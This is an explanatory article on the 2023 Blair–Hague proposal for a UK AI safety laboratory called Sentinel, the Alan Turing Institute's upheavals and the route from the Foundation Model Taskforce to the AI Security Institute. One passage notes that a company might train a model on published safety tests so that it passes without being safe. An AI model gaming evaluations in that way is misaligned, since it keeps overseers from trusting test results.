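# The Tony Blair Institute's 2023 proposal for Sentinel, a national AI safety laboratory

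## What Blair and Hague proposed in June 2023

In June 2023, two former British party leaders, Tony Blair and William Hague, asked the UK government to found a national AI safety laboratory, with Sentinel as a placeholder name. Its staff would have tested the most advanced AI systems, studied how they work and looked for ways to keep them under control. The government never created a body of that name, but the UK now has an AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), which tests AI models for the government. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to the Mythos models of the American company Anthropic in 2026.

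### Background

The proposal fills about four pages of Blair and Hague's forty-page report, *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* (2023). The Tony Blair Institute, a non-profit policy and advisory organisation that Blair founded, published it on 13 June 2023. Blair had been a Labour prime minister, and Hague had led the Conservatives against him in the 2001 general election. The PDF edition lists Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth as authors. Phillips had been a special adviser to the prime minister on science and technology, according to The Spectator's *Should we fear AI?*. In an article for The Times that February, Hague and Blair (2023) had welcomed the fact that technology "transcends partisan politics", and they addressed the June report to all parties.

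The June paper was a sequel to Blair and Hague's first *A New National Purpose*, subtitled *Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain*, which came out on 22 February 2023 and covered science policy as a whole, from pension funds to planning law. Two of the February paper's recommendations look like early versions of Sentinel. One was for an "elite public-sector research effort" modelled on the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, so that the state would own and understand general-purpose AI instead of depending on outside suppliers. The other was for a multilateral scientific project, inspired partly by the International Space Station and the physics laboratory CERN, to develop AI safely under liberal democratic oversight. The laboratory proposed in February would have built AI for use in public services. By June the main task had become studying AI that other people had built, a large change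 in four months, though the June text keeps parts of the earlier idea.

In March 2023, an independent panel of experts completed a review of the UK's computing capacity. In April the government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million and a structure borrowed from the team that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The government had also promised £900 million for an exascale supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. The UK had no general AI law, and existing regulators dealt with AI in their own sectors. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced that the UK would host a global AI summit later that year, the technology news site Verdict reported. He wanted Britain to be the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation, according to The Independent's *UK should set up 'national lab' to become world leader in AI*. The Taskforce was already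 two months old when Blair and Hague published their proposal, which matters for any claim about their influence.

### The argument for a public laboratory

The report is mostly about frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June 2023 the leading example was OpenAI's GPT-4. Training such a model takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Only someone who holds the weights can run and examine the model without the developer's permission. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work.

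Compute largely explains why companies led the field. Blair and Hague estimated that training a model like OpenAI's cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that billion-dollar training runs would soon follow. They calculated that, under the plans of the time, the entire British state would have roughly as much compute in 2026 as training GPT-4 had required in 2022, and would need it for many other purposes too.

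Blair and Hague argue that American technology companies do most frontier research and employ most of the best people. Many of these companies have "behaved very responsibly", they write, but competition means that safety is not their priority, so a government cannot rely on this lasting. The companies might also grow more powerful than the state. For these reasons, Blair and Hague conclude that somebody has to regulate them.

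But Blair and Hague argued that a government cannot regulate something "it neither understands nor can predict", and they thought the British state understood very little about AI. Its advisers had overlooked the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and then the models too, until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Recent AI strategies from the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, contained little or nothing about these models. The people who understood the technology worked for the companies, so without its own researchers, the government would have to take advice from the firms it was trying to regulate.

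The last and most original step in the argument is that regulating AI requires research. AI developers have no theory that predicts what a model will be able to do. They find out by training it, and people keep discovering new capabilities in existing models. A regulator therefore can't just write a safety standard and check whether companies meet it, because nobody yet knows which tests would reveal a dangerous model. Blair and Hague use the slogan "regulation is research; research is regulation" and call for a joint programme to do both.

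The whole case starts from the claim about competition, but Blair and Hague give it one sentence and no example. The claim about expertise is stronger, since they can point to specific things that official advisers missed. Even if regulation needs research, it does not follow that a new national laboratory should do it. A regulator could commission studies from universities or borrow staff from industry, and the same report recommends year-long "tours of duty" in government for AI engineers. Blair and Hague would presumably reply that ordinary public bodies cannot hire the right people. The February report had complained of public-sector pay controls, six-month recruitment processes and Treasury business cases that must state in advance what research will discover. If that diagnosis is right, a new body with new rules makes sense, but this argument is about British administration and depends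 very little on the nature of AI.

### Objectives, red lines and membership

At the centre of Sentinel would have been a physical public-sector laboratory. It would take over the ground of the Alan Turing Institute, whose AI work Blair and Hague wanted to wind down. They gave it three objectives:

- Develop methods "to interrogate and interpret" advanced AI systems, along with ways to control and contain them, and devise regulation at the same time. Staff would work out which evaluations are the right ones and invent new ones. They would also decide which to keep secret, because a company might train a future model on a published test, and the model could then pass without being safe. The work would concentrate on the most capable models of the day.
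- Keep the UK and its partners close to the cutting edge, and advise their governments. Sentinel might, for instance, assess whether superintelligent AI was likely within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown. It should understand the frontier and should not push capabilities further "absent safety improvements".
- Pay for other kinds of AI. Companies were concentrating on large language models, the type behind ChatGPT, because those made commercial sense. The state should look for algorithms that people can interpret and control more easily and that, "if scaled, could offer similar capabilities in a safer way".

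Blair and Hague described four design features as "red lines" and warned that a laboratory that lacked any of them would probably fail. Sentinel must have enough money to work at the cutting edge and the freedom to partner with companies quickly. It must have freedoms like those of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research that Parliament had exempted from many normal government rules. A technical expert must run it, perhaps someone who had led a frontier company's laboratory. It must also have strong information security, to stop dangerous models leaking to hostile actors and to contain any dangerous system on site.

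Blair and Hague modelled Sentinel's recruitment on the 1940s, when leading mathematicians and physicists turned to security problems, but they wanted lawyers, economists and philosophers as well as engineers and scientists. They also expected Sentinel to give rise to a British industry that audits AI systems for paying customers.

Blair and Hague suggested that frontier companies might voluntarily pledge to give Sentinel's staff "the codes and other details of their models" to analyse. If enough countries supported the approach, the pledge could become a legal requirement. In return, companies might receive public data for training new models. Later, international legislation could make membership compulsory for AI companies above a certain size, and companies might have to run Sentinel's evaluations before selling their most capable models to the governments of member countries.

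The phrase "codes and other details" is oddly vague, given that everything else in the proposal depends on this access. Source code shows how a company built a model, but an outsider needs the weights to run the finished model. Some evaluations only require putting questions to a model and reading its answers, while interpreting its inner workings requires the weights or something close to them. Blair and Hague never specify which kind of access they wanted.

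Blair and Hague proposed that the UK start at once and invite allies to join, without waiting for agreement. They compared the arrangement to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, except that the UK would charge members no premium and would not use membership as leverage in unrelated negotiations. The prime minister would tell bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, about the plan and offer their staff visits. Blair and Hague thought Britain was suited to lead because DeepMind's headquarters had drawn talent to London. They believed the US government would hesitate to do such research itself and the EU lacked a comparable technical community.

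Sentinel would "loosely resemble a version of CERN", where European states pool money for physics experiments that none would pay for alone. It would also aim to be the "brain" of an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries use nuclear material peacefully. At first it would promote best practice in the top AI companies, and within five years it would take on the international regulation of AI as a whole.

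### What it would have cost

Blair and Hague did not say how much Sentinel would cost. The only comparison they gave was DeepMind, which they said had been spending about £1 billion a year "prior to its merger with Google", mainly on salaries and compute. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, as TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable* (2021) recounts, so "merger" must refer loosely to April 2023, when Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The amount is believable, since City AM's *Google owned AI firm DeepMind turns profit for first time* put staff costs alone at £780 million for 2020.

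Set against the other sums in the two 2023 reports, £1 billion a year is a lot of money:

| Spending | Amount | DeepMind's £1 billion a year, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million in total | 10 times as much |
| All UK state spending on AI (Blair and Hague's estimate) | £200–300 million a year | About 3 to 5 times as much |
| ARIA, actual budget | About £200 million a year on average | 5 times as much |
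| ARIA, budget that Blair and Hague recommended | At least £2 billion a year | Half as much |

The gap is larger than the Taskforce row shows, because that row compares a single allocation with an annual budget. Blair and Hague admit that the estimate of state spending is rough, but a Sentinel on DeepMind's scale would have cost several times everything the government was then spending on AI. The one source of money they suggested, the Turing's AI funding, could have covered only a small part of the cost, because the Turing's public grant was already part of that government spending.

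The last row shows that Blair and Hague were willing to name a figure when they had one in mind. They gave none for Sentinel, and warned only that having no laboratory would be better than having one too small to matter globally. A minister could tell from this that Sentinel would be expensive, but not how much to ask the Treasury for.

Blair and Hague also weakened their own standard by citing Mila, the Montreal institute led by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, to show that public laboratories can do first-rate work. Mila ranked 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers on a relatively small budget, and elsewhere they used it to argue that lack of money did not fully explain the Turing's poor record. The two positions may be consistent if producing good papers costs much less than keeping up with frontier models, but Blair and Hague do not make this point.

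Verdict mistakenly reported that Blair and Hague wanted funding "on the scale of HS2", Britain's high-speed railway project, to build the national laboratory. Hague, whom Verdict quoted, put the cost of the railway at £100 billion, about 100 times DeepMind's annual spending. The comparison with HS2 comes from a different chapter of the report, under the heading "Boost Investment Sharply", and concerns AI together with "the broader science-and-technology revolution". There the report recommends multi-decade investment in infrastructure, talent and research, with a large share for AI. Verdict's article also gave the June report the title of the February one.

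### Tensions in the design

It is unclear whether Sentinel would have regulated anybody, because calling it the "brain" of a regulator could mean that it would advise or that it would decide. Within the UK, Blair and Hague describe it as an adviser and want a separate regulator, founded "in tandem with Sentinel" and close to its research. Internationally, they want Sentinel to become the regulatory function itself. CERN and the IAEA differ in the same way, since CERN has no authority over companies or governments and the IAEA does not exist to do frontier physics.

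Researchers try out methods that may turn out to be wrong, but a regulator's decision can keep a product off the market, and the company affected will want to see the grounds for it. According to Blair and Hague, nobody yet knew which evaluations were right, and Sentinel would have to keep some of them secret. A company could fairly have complained about failing an experimental test it was not allowed to see.

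Sentinel's relations with the companies also look awkward. In its early years it would have depended on them for models, because the pledges were voluntary, and for much of its staff, because they had the expertise. Its director might well have come from one of them, yet the laboratory would have had to judge their products. When Blair and Hague discuss bringing industry staff into the Taskforce, they ask for a light code of conduct to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They propose no such safeguard for Sentinel. Legal powers were supposed to come later, if other countries agreed, so the laboratory would have had the least leverage in the years when it most needed to prove itself.

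The instruction to stay near the frontier without advancing it makes sense for a body that only tests, because staff can evaluate another organisation's model without training a rival to it. But Sentinel was also supposed to look for new algorithms that might match the abilities of language models. Success would have been an advance in capability, and others could have copied it and removed the safety features. The words "absent safety improvements" permit such work and leave Sentinel to decide whether its own inventions are safe enough. This part of the proposal most clearly reflects the February plan. DeepMind spent its £1 billion a year on advancing the frontier, so its budget is a much more natural benchmark for a state laboratory that builds AI than for one that inspects it.

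Sentinel would also have had to balance openness against security. Blair and Hague wanted foreign members, visiting officials and shared staff in a building that might hold models too dangerous to leak. This is probably the easiest of these problems to solve, since other institutions manage it with clearances and closed areas, but the report contains no plan for it.

Finally, Sentinel's work would have overlapped with that of an existing body, the Foundation Model Taskforce. Blair and Hague supported the Taskforce and wanted it to have more money and a head who reported directly to the prime minister. One of the two objectives they gave it was to "drive the creation of safe, democratic AI". They discuss the Taskforce and Sentinel in separate chapters and do not explain how the two would divide the work or whether one might become the other.

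### Early reactions

Most of the coverage singled out the laboratory from the report's dozens of recommendations. The Independent led with it and correctly gave DeepMind's budget only as a point of reference. Times Higher Education presented it as a way to reduce Britain's reliance on DeepMind, a concern the report raises but a minor part of its case for Sentinel. *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain* (Smith, 2023), an interview for the start-up news site Sifted, was more sceptical. Its headline added that Blair was "just not quite sure how it should work".

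People who worried about AI risk received the proposal more warmly. The institute's staff posted it on the online forum of the effective altruism movement, where AI safety is a major concern. One commenter called the report "by far the most comprehensive set of policy proposals I've seen" and praised Sentinel in particular. The commenter did not agree with everything in the report but hoped the government would take it seriously. This is a single comment from a sympathetic audience, so it is weak evidence of wider support.

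Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* is a set of notes responding to the report, written by an investor who sat on the institute's launch panel. The investor liked the report's ambition on research spending and shared its low opinion of the Turing, but did not accept the alarm about advanced AI. The investor argued that nobody had shown a path from current systems to a "God-like AI" bent on destroying the world, and that large companies had commercial reasons to favour a licensing system that would burden their open-source competitors. The notes also supported the government's existing approach of leaving specific harms to existing regulators. The disagreement about advanced AI matters for Sentinel because only people who think superintelligent machines may be coming would see a reason to spend £1 billion a year on a laboratory to control them.

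The Alan Turing Institute, which stood to lose its AI work, gave the angriest reply. Sir Adrian Smith, then its director, told Times Higher Education that the Tony Blair Institute had not sought a wide range of opinions and that its comments on the Turing were "ill-informed". He said the government needed a trusted adviser on AI and that the Turing was "uniquely placed" to be one.

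## The Alan Turing Institute, which Sentinel was to replace

### The institute in 2023

The Alan Turing Institute began as a joint venture between universities to study data science. In June 2013 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, proposed a national centre for work on algorithms, and in the 2014 Budget the government promised £42 million over five years. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds university research, held a competition to choose the founding partners. Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick won, and each contributed £5 million. The institute opened in 2015 with its headquarters in the British Library in London. It took on AI only in 2017, at the government's request, and eight more universities became members the following year.

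Much of the research came from academics who kept their university jobs. They often worked at the Turing a couple of days a week at most, according to *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay on Alec Muffett's blog. The essay is hostile and most of the insiders it quotes are anonymous, but it describes how the institute worked in considerable detail.

By 2023 the Turing was receiving £15 million a year in core funding, according to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). This mostly paid for rent, IT, management and other running costs, with some left for research. Other money came from research grants and from partners such as HSBC, Roche and Accenture. *Turing 2.0* (2023), the strategy the institute published that March and was following when Blair and Hague wrote, organised its research around three "grand challenges": defence and national security,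 the environment, and healthcare.

### The charge and the replies

Blair and Hague wrote that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge of international AI developments". They criticised its latest strategy for making "little to no mention" of large language models or of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. They argued that a lack of money did not fully explain the failure, because Mila and EleutherAI, a small group that builds open-source language models, had made a lot of progress on relatively low budgets.

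Blair and Hague recommended winding down the Turing's AI function "by redirecting funding to launch a new effort", namely Sentinel. The Turing could then concentrate on digital twins, which are computer models of real systems, such as energy grids or farms, that researchers update with data from those systems. Blair and Hague wanted a new body because they thought that turning the Turing towards modern AI would mean replacing too many people.

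The charge was not new. Blair and Hague cited an earlier post from the Royal Statistical Society's data science and AI section, and Martin Goodson, then of that society, called the Turing "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". The part about the strategy is also well supported. According to the essay on Muffett's blog, the 66 pages of *Turing 2.0* mention large language models once, and the institute's output before early 2023 does not mention them at all. The Turing's main conference that year had one talk on generative AI, by Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of language models.

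Sir Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, called these comments ill-informed and offered the institute as a trusted adviser. He told Times Higher Education that it had succeeded in applying AI with partners in industry, government and charities, and in bringing experts together. He asked the government for "significant investment" to support this work. His statement did not address language models.

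Senior researchers at the Turing addressed that point in 2023, arguing that language models had caught the whole world by surprise. "Hindsight is a wonderful thing," said Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor who was then the institute's director of foundational AI research. This defence is weak, because in 2019 British newspapers had covered OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and the widely read State of AI Report had discussed language models.

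Other academics objected to the new direction of AI policy in general. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist and former member of the government's AI Council, condemned a "tech bro takeover" and accused ministers of ignoring cutting-edge work in universities. Her complaint is about who advises the government and does not show that the Turing had advised it well.

### What the funder's reviewers found

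A panel of outside experts reviewed the Turing for EPSRC between May and December 2023, and EPSRC published the review in April 2024. The panel's assessment is more reliable than those of Blair and Hague or Smith, because the panel interviewed people on all sides and had no rival institution to promote. It found "strong evidence" of high-quality research, including Project Bluebird, a partnership with the air traffic control company NATS that had produced an AI system able to control a section of airspace in live trials. The panel recommended giving the institute at least £15 million a year for another five years if it met four conditions.

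Those conditions covered governance, strategy, an implementation plan and finances, and they followed severe criticism. Every member of the board could veto decisions, which slowed change. The founding universities still dominated the board although they no longer provided core funding. The panel struggled to work out how the Turing had spent its core grant, and received no financial plan for the next five years. It also told the funders not to copy the original set-up elsewhere without understanding the consequences.

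The evidence also went against Smith's claim about the trusted adviser. Some departments valued the Turing's advice, but others told the panel that it could not always respond as quickly as they needed. A former government insider quoted in the essay had waited 18 months for a Covid analysis that, in the insider's view, a competent team could have finished in one month. This is a single anonymous account, but it fits what the panel heard. The panel also recorded disagreement about whether any one organisation could be the definitive adviser on AI, and thought the Turing would need a stronger mandate and much more money to try.

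The panel judged the Turing on the quality of its programme, its strategy, its management and the value it added. The criteria did not include keeping up with frontier companies, so the review neither confirms nor refutes Blair and Hague's central charge. The panel mostly blamed the Turing's problems on the way universities controlled it, whereas Blair and Hague thought it had the wrong experts.

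The two explanations are probably connected. Senior British computer scientists had traditionally been strong in other branches of AI, and many doubted that deep learning, the method behind language models, would go far. Their universities controlled the institute, so it was unlikely to prioritise deep learning. The founders also had a financial interest in the existing arrangement. According to the essay, in 2019 they paid in £5 million between them and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer members paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million.

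In the talk *Ten years of Turing* (2025), a Cambridge insider was just as critical of the institute's design, calling the initial set-up "daft" because it was both exclusive and fragmented. But the speaker also complained that "noisy side channels from government" undermined the independence of research, which is a reason to doubt that closer direction by ministers would have solved the problem.

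### Whether frontier research was a fair test

It would be unfair to blame the Turing for failing to build a rival to GPT-4. Its core grant was 1.5 per cent of DeepMind's annual budget, which Blair and Hague put at £1 billion, and nobody had told it to train large models. EPSRC's panel found that the institute, its funders and the government had never settled the balance between doing its own research and bringing other researchers together. An institute can do well at bringing universities together without producing a famous model.

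The comparison with Mila and EleutherAI only partly answers this objection. Neither kept pace with the largest companies, so the comparison doesn't show that the Turing could have kept Britain at the cutting edge, only that it could have done useful work on modern AI without a vast budget. Even then, Mila had a large advantage in Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on neural networks when most of the field ignored them.

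Blair and Hague were right about the Turing by a lower standard, which is much harder to dismiss. An adviser on AI has to notice when the technology changes, even if it does not train frontier models. The Turing described its own purpose as making "great leaps in data science and artificial intelligence research", and its director was offering it to the government as an adviser on AI. *Turing 2.0* appeared about four months after ChatGPT and still had almost nothing on language models.

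Blair and Hague's remedy was less convincing than their diagnosis. Most of the core grant paid for running costs, and the Turing would still have needed an office and managers for its digital-twin work, so closing the AI programmes would have released little of that money for Sentinel. The government would also have found it hard to separate the two kinds of work. Digital twins were a strength of the Turing, and the panel praised its research on them in energy and agriculture, but much of this was also AI research. The Engineer's *A national UK programme in AI and digital twins* describes a Turing project that combines the two to study climate and biodiversity. Blair and Hague do not explain which work would have counted as part of the "AI function".

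### Upheaval, 2024 to 2026

The government at first did the opposite of what Blair and Hague had recommended. In March 2024, nine months after their report, it gave the institute another £100 million over five years for work on health, the environment and defence. The institute's managers accepted that it had to change, and the Alan Turing Institute (2024) wrote in its annual report that its best route to large-scale impact was "to become more focused".

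The Turing had to cut projects and jobs to become more focused. In October 2024 it began a redundancy consultation that affected about 140 of its 440 staff. In December, 93 employees wrote to the board that they had no confidence in the executive team. They complained about the redundancies, the lack of women in senior posts and the institute's direction.

Pressure from ministers grew under the Labour government elected in July 2024. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, recommended that ministers consider the "full potential" of the Turing. The essay on Muffett's blog reads this as a polite way of saying that the institute was not doing its job.

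In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Turing that defence and national security projects "should form a core" of its activities, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025). Kyle also wanted new leaders, and warned that the government might review the institute's long-term funding. The think tank in the headline, the Centre for British Progress, proposed replacing the whole board and hiring a chief executive with defence experience. Meanwhile, staff complained to the Charity Commission about the institute's governance and culture.

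In an opinion piece for UnHerd on 14 August, Chalmers (2025) described a minister pleading by letter with a public body that ignored him. He blamed the coalition government of 2010–15 for handing science policy to universities and research councils. On 15 August the Turing gave way and promised to "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities (*Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure*, Times Higher Education, 2025). In the House of Lords on 3 September, the Liberal Democrat Lord Fox said the institute seemed to be "descending into chaos and internecine struggle" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The next day the Turing announced that Jean Innes, who had succeeded Smith as chief executive in 2023, would step down.

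Kyle lost the technology post in a reshuffle that same month, but the policy survived. Some academics disliked it. Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the Alan Turing Institute CEO is stepping down* that a narrow focus on defence might exclude many researchers. The change was less drastic at first. Horton (2025) reported in October, in *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*, that the Turing's new programme still covered health and the environment as well as defence, the same three subjects as *Turing 2.0*.

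In April 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body, increased the pressure on the Turing by releasing a midterm review. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the reviewers again found scientific excellence, but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and told the Turing to bring back external scientific advice. UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026. The chair, Doug Gurr, left in April to lead the competition regulator. The Charity Commission had closed its case in March after giving the trustees formal advice, without opening an inquiry.

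### George Williamson's case for British-controlled AI

The new chief executive, George Williamson, came from the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies. In an interview with The Guardian in October 2026, he argued that the UK should not depend "solely on systems we can't inspect or control", especially in defence, critical infrastructure and healthcare. For a period in June, the US government had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models, as Stan (2026) explains in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head*. Williamson wanted Britain to have some AI that it could use without anyone's permission. He accepted that the Turing could not match big companies' budgets, and suggested that it build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

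This is a sensible argument for a backup. A hospital or power company could go on using a British model if a foreign supplier withdrew its own. But a small model cannot do everything a frontier model can, so Williamson's plan would reduce the damage from losing access without removing the dependence. He would probably agree, since "solely" leaves room for foreign systems. The Council for Science and Technology, whose letter had led to the Turing's creation, made a similar case that month. It warned that without urgent action the UK risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

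Blair and Hague had also worried about relying on others for AI, though in 2023 they were thinking mainly of companies, while Williamson was responding to a foreign government. They differ more on what to do. Blair and Hague thought a laboratory too small to matter globally was worse than none, but Williamson believes a modest institute can be "ambitious" without copying the frontier companies. He also told The Guardian that he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry put on the chance of AI wiping out humanity, whereas Sentinel's purpose was to prepare for superintelligent machines.

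### How the outcome compares with the recommendation

The Turing has lost staff, projects and most of its old leadership, and the government has assigned the testing of frontier models to a different body. In these respects, events resemble what Blair and Hague asked for. But the Turing kept its AI work and its public funding, and ministers narrowed its focus towards security rather than digital twins, which Blair and Hague favoured.

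Nobody appears to have traced any of this to their report. The essay on Muffett's blog comes closest, beginning a history of criticism of the Turing with a passage from Blair and Hague and continuing through Goodson, Clifford's plan and the EPSRC review, but it does not claim that one led to another. The dates count against a link to at least the EPSRC review, whose panel started work in May 2023, a month before Blair and Hague published, as part of UKRI's routine reviews of every institute it funds.

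The Turing's own record is a more obvious source of the turn to defence. EPSRC's panel had praised its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, and even the essay, which found little else to admire, recommended that the government keep the centre, perhaps as a sister organisation to the AI Security Institute. Blair and Hague did not mention the centre.

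## From the Foundation Model Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

### How a taskforce became an institute

The UK government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence strategy, and gave it £100 million in April. At that point the taskforce was mainly a plan for using AI. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would pay for infrastructure and AI in public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. Ministers also wanted the models to be safe and reliable, partly because they thought the public would not adopt them otherwise.

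In May, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) recounts that he surprised them by turning from the economy to the risks of AI, and that each of them agreed to let the Taskforce test models before release. Sunak announced the agreement at a London technology conference on 12 June, the day before Blair and Hague published their report.

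On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual State of AI Report, as the Taskforce's chair. By then its priorities had changed. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first and made preparing for the autumn's global summit a key task. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and it became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the summit at Bletchley Park.

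The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body three functions: evaluating advanced AI, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The Taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI, stayed with the department's policy staff. This arrangement, which made the Taskforce itself the safety body, settled a question that Blair and Hague had left open.

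### Whether Blair and Hague influenced the government

The Taskforce, its first £100 million and Sunak's agreement with the companies all came before the June report, so the report cannot have prompted them. The Taskforce did turn from adoption towards safety between April and 18 June, and the report came out during that period. But the Downing Street meeting also took place then, and Sunak had already said in his speech of 12 June that leading on AI meant leading on AI safety. The report came out only five days before 18 June, which is very little time for a think tank's report to change the purpose of a public body.

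Blair and Hague's February paper fits the dates better. It proposed an elite public research effort a few weeks before the government announced the Taskforce, and ministers then said they wanted "sovereign" national capabilities in AI. But a few weeks is little time for a government to act on a proposal, and the laboratory proposed in February was different from Sentinel.

The June report also made three requests about bodies that already existed, and it is possible to check what happened to each.

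Blair and Hague wanted the head of the Taskforce to report directly to the prime minister. The government had already announced in April that the Taskforce would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and it repeated this when it appointed Hogarth. The arrangement they wanted was therefore largely in place, except that the technology secretary kept a share of the oversight.

Blair and Hague also asked for an urgent review of the Taskforce's £100 million. The government had called this sum "initial" since April, so it probably expected to spend more. In November the department promised to maintain annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. This was a long-term commitment, but it did not provide the rapid increase they had in mind.

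Their third request was to dissolve the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised ministers since 2019. The council last met on 21 June, eight days after the report came out, according to the UK government's *AI Council* page, and ministers confirmed on 7 July that it had ended. Of the three requests, this is the closest match in time. But members' terms, limited to three years, were running out, and a white paper in March had already promised to review the council's role, according to the UK government's *AI Council* (2023). The minister Paul Scully gave MPs the same explanation in October and said that a larger group of advisers would bring in more varied views, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023).

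Ministers could have appointed new members, so expiring terms don't fully explain the decision. The replacement also differed slightly from what Blair and Hague had recommended. They wanted the government to give priority to advice from "leading global tech companies", but the department invited all the old members, including Sir Adrian Smith of the Turing and Dame Wendy Hall, to stay on as individual advisers.

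People who were involved give a different origin for the institute. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to the Downing Street meeting, where Sunak recalled the three executives telling him that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. Neither The New York Times nor TIME mentions Blair and Hague's report in its history of the institute, and the department did not cite the report in the founding paper. Zandermann, a policy analyst who contributed to the report, calls it "influential" in a biographical note for an academic journal, but the note does not identify a decision that the report changed.

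The people around the report were close to government. James Phillips had advised a prime minister before he co-wrote it. Darren Jones, a Labour MP who sat on the Air Street Press author's panel at the launch, became a Treasury minister in 2024. Kirsty Innes, a contributor, became an adviser to the technology secretary in 2025, when the institute was almost two years old. These connections make influence plausible, but ideas could just as easily have passed from Downing Street to the report. The most likely explanation is that ministers and the people who wrote the report belonged to the same small circle and reacted to ChatGPT in similar ways. None of the evidence above documents a causal link between the Sentinel proposal and the institute.

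### The move to security, and to the prime minister's office

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The 2023 founding paper had also included tests for bias, discrimination and damage to democracy.

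The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, saw the change as a turn towards military use of AI. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) drew attention to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that security weaknesses in frontier models could themselves endanger the country. But the UK institute's own research probably changed less than its new name suggests. Its list of concerns in 2023 already included weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control, and ten months after the renaming it published a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions.

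Andy Burnham made a bigger administrative change when he became prime minister in July 2026. He dissolved the science department and moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described the result as scattering technology policy across government. But the institute ended up closer to the prime minister, as Blair and Hague had wanted for the Taskforce. The move came three years later, as part of a general reorganisation of government, so it is weak evidence that anyone was following their advice.

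### The institute and Sentinel's red lines

Blair and Hague warned that a laboratory without enough money, freedom or technical leadership would probably fail. The institute falls short of what they asked for on all three:

| | What Blair and Hague wanted | What the institute has had |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Enough to work at the cutting edge, with DeepMind's £1 billion a year for reference | £100 million at the start; £360 million of government backing reported in May 2026; another £120 million announced that October |
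| Freedom | Legal freedoms like ARIA's and the ability to recruit top technical talent | No separate legal status; about 100 staff, with a pay ceiling of £145,000 below the senior leaders |
| Leadership | A technical expert, such as the head of a frontier company's laboratory | A technology investor as chair, with technical experts in other senior posts |

The New York Times does not say what period the £360 million covers, so it cannot be read as an annual budget. If the institute and the Taskforce had spent all of it between April 2023 and May 2026, their spending would have averaged about £120 million a year, roughly an eighth of DeepMind's budget. If the total includes money for later years, they spent less. The extra £120 million comes from a package of measures that ministers set out before the October 2026 budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard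 against AI risks*. Together, the two sums are less than half of what DeepMind was spending in one year. Neither includes the value of the priority access to public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, that the founding paper promised the institute.

The institute matters globally, although it is too small to do so by Blair and Hague's standard. The equivalent American body was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Australia opened an AI security centre after Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, went there to meet government leaders, and by May 2026 the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that resembled the British approach. This suggests that DeepMind was the wrong comparison, because the institute mainly tests models that companies have already paid to train.

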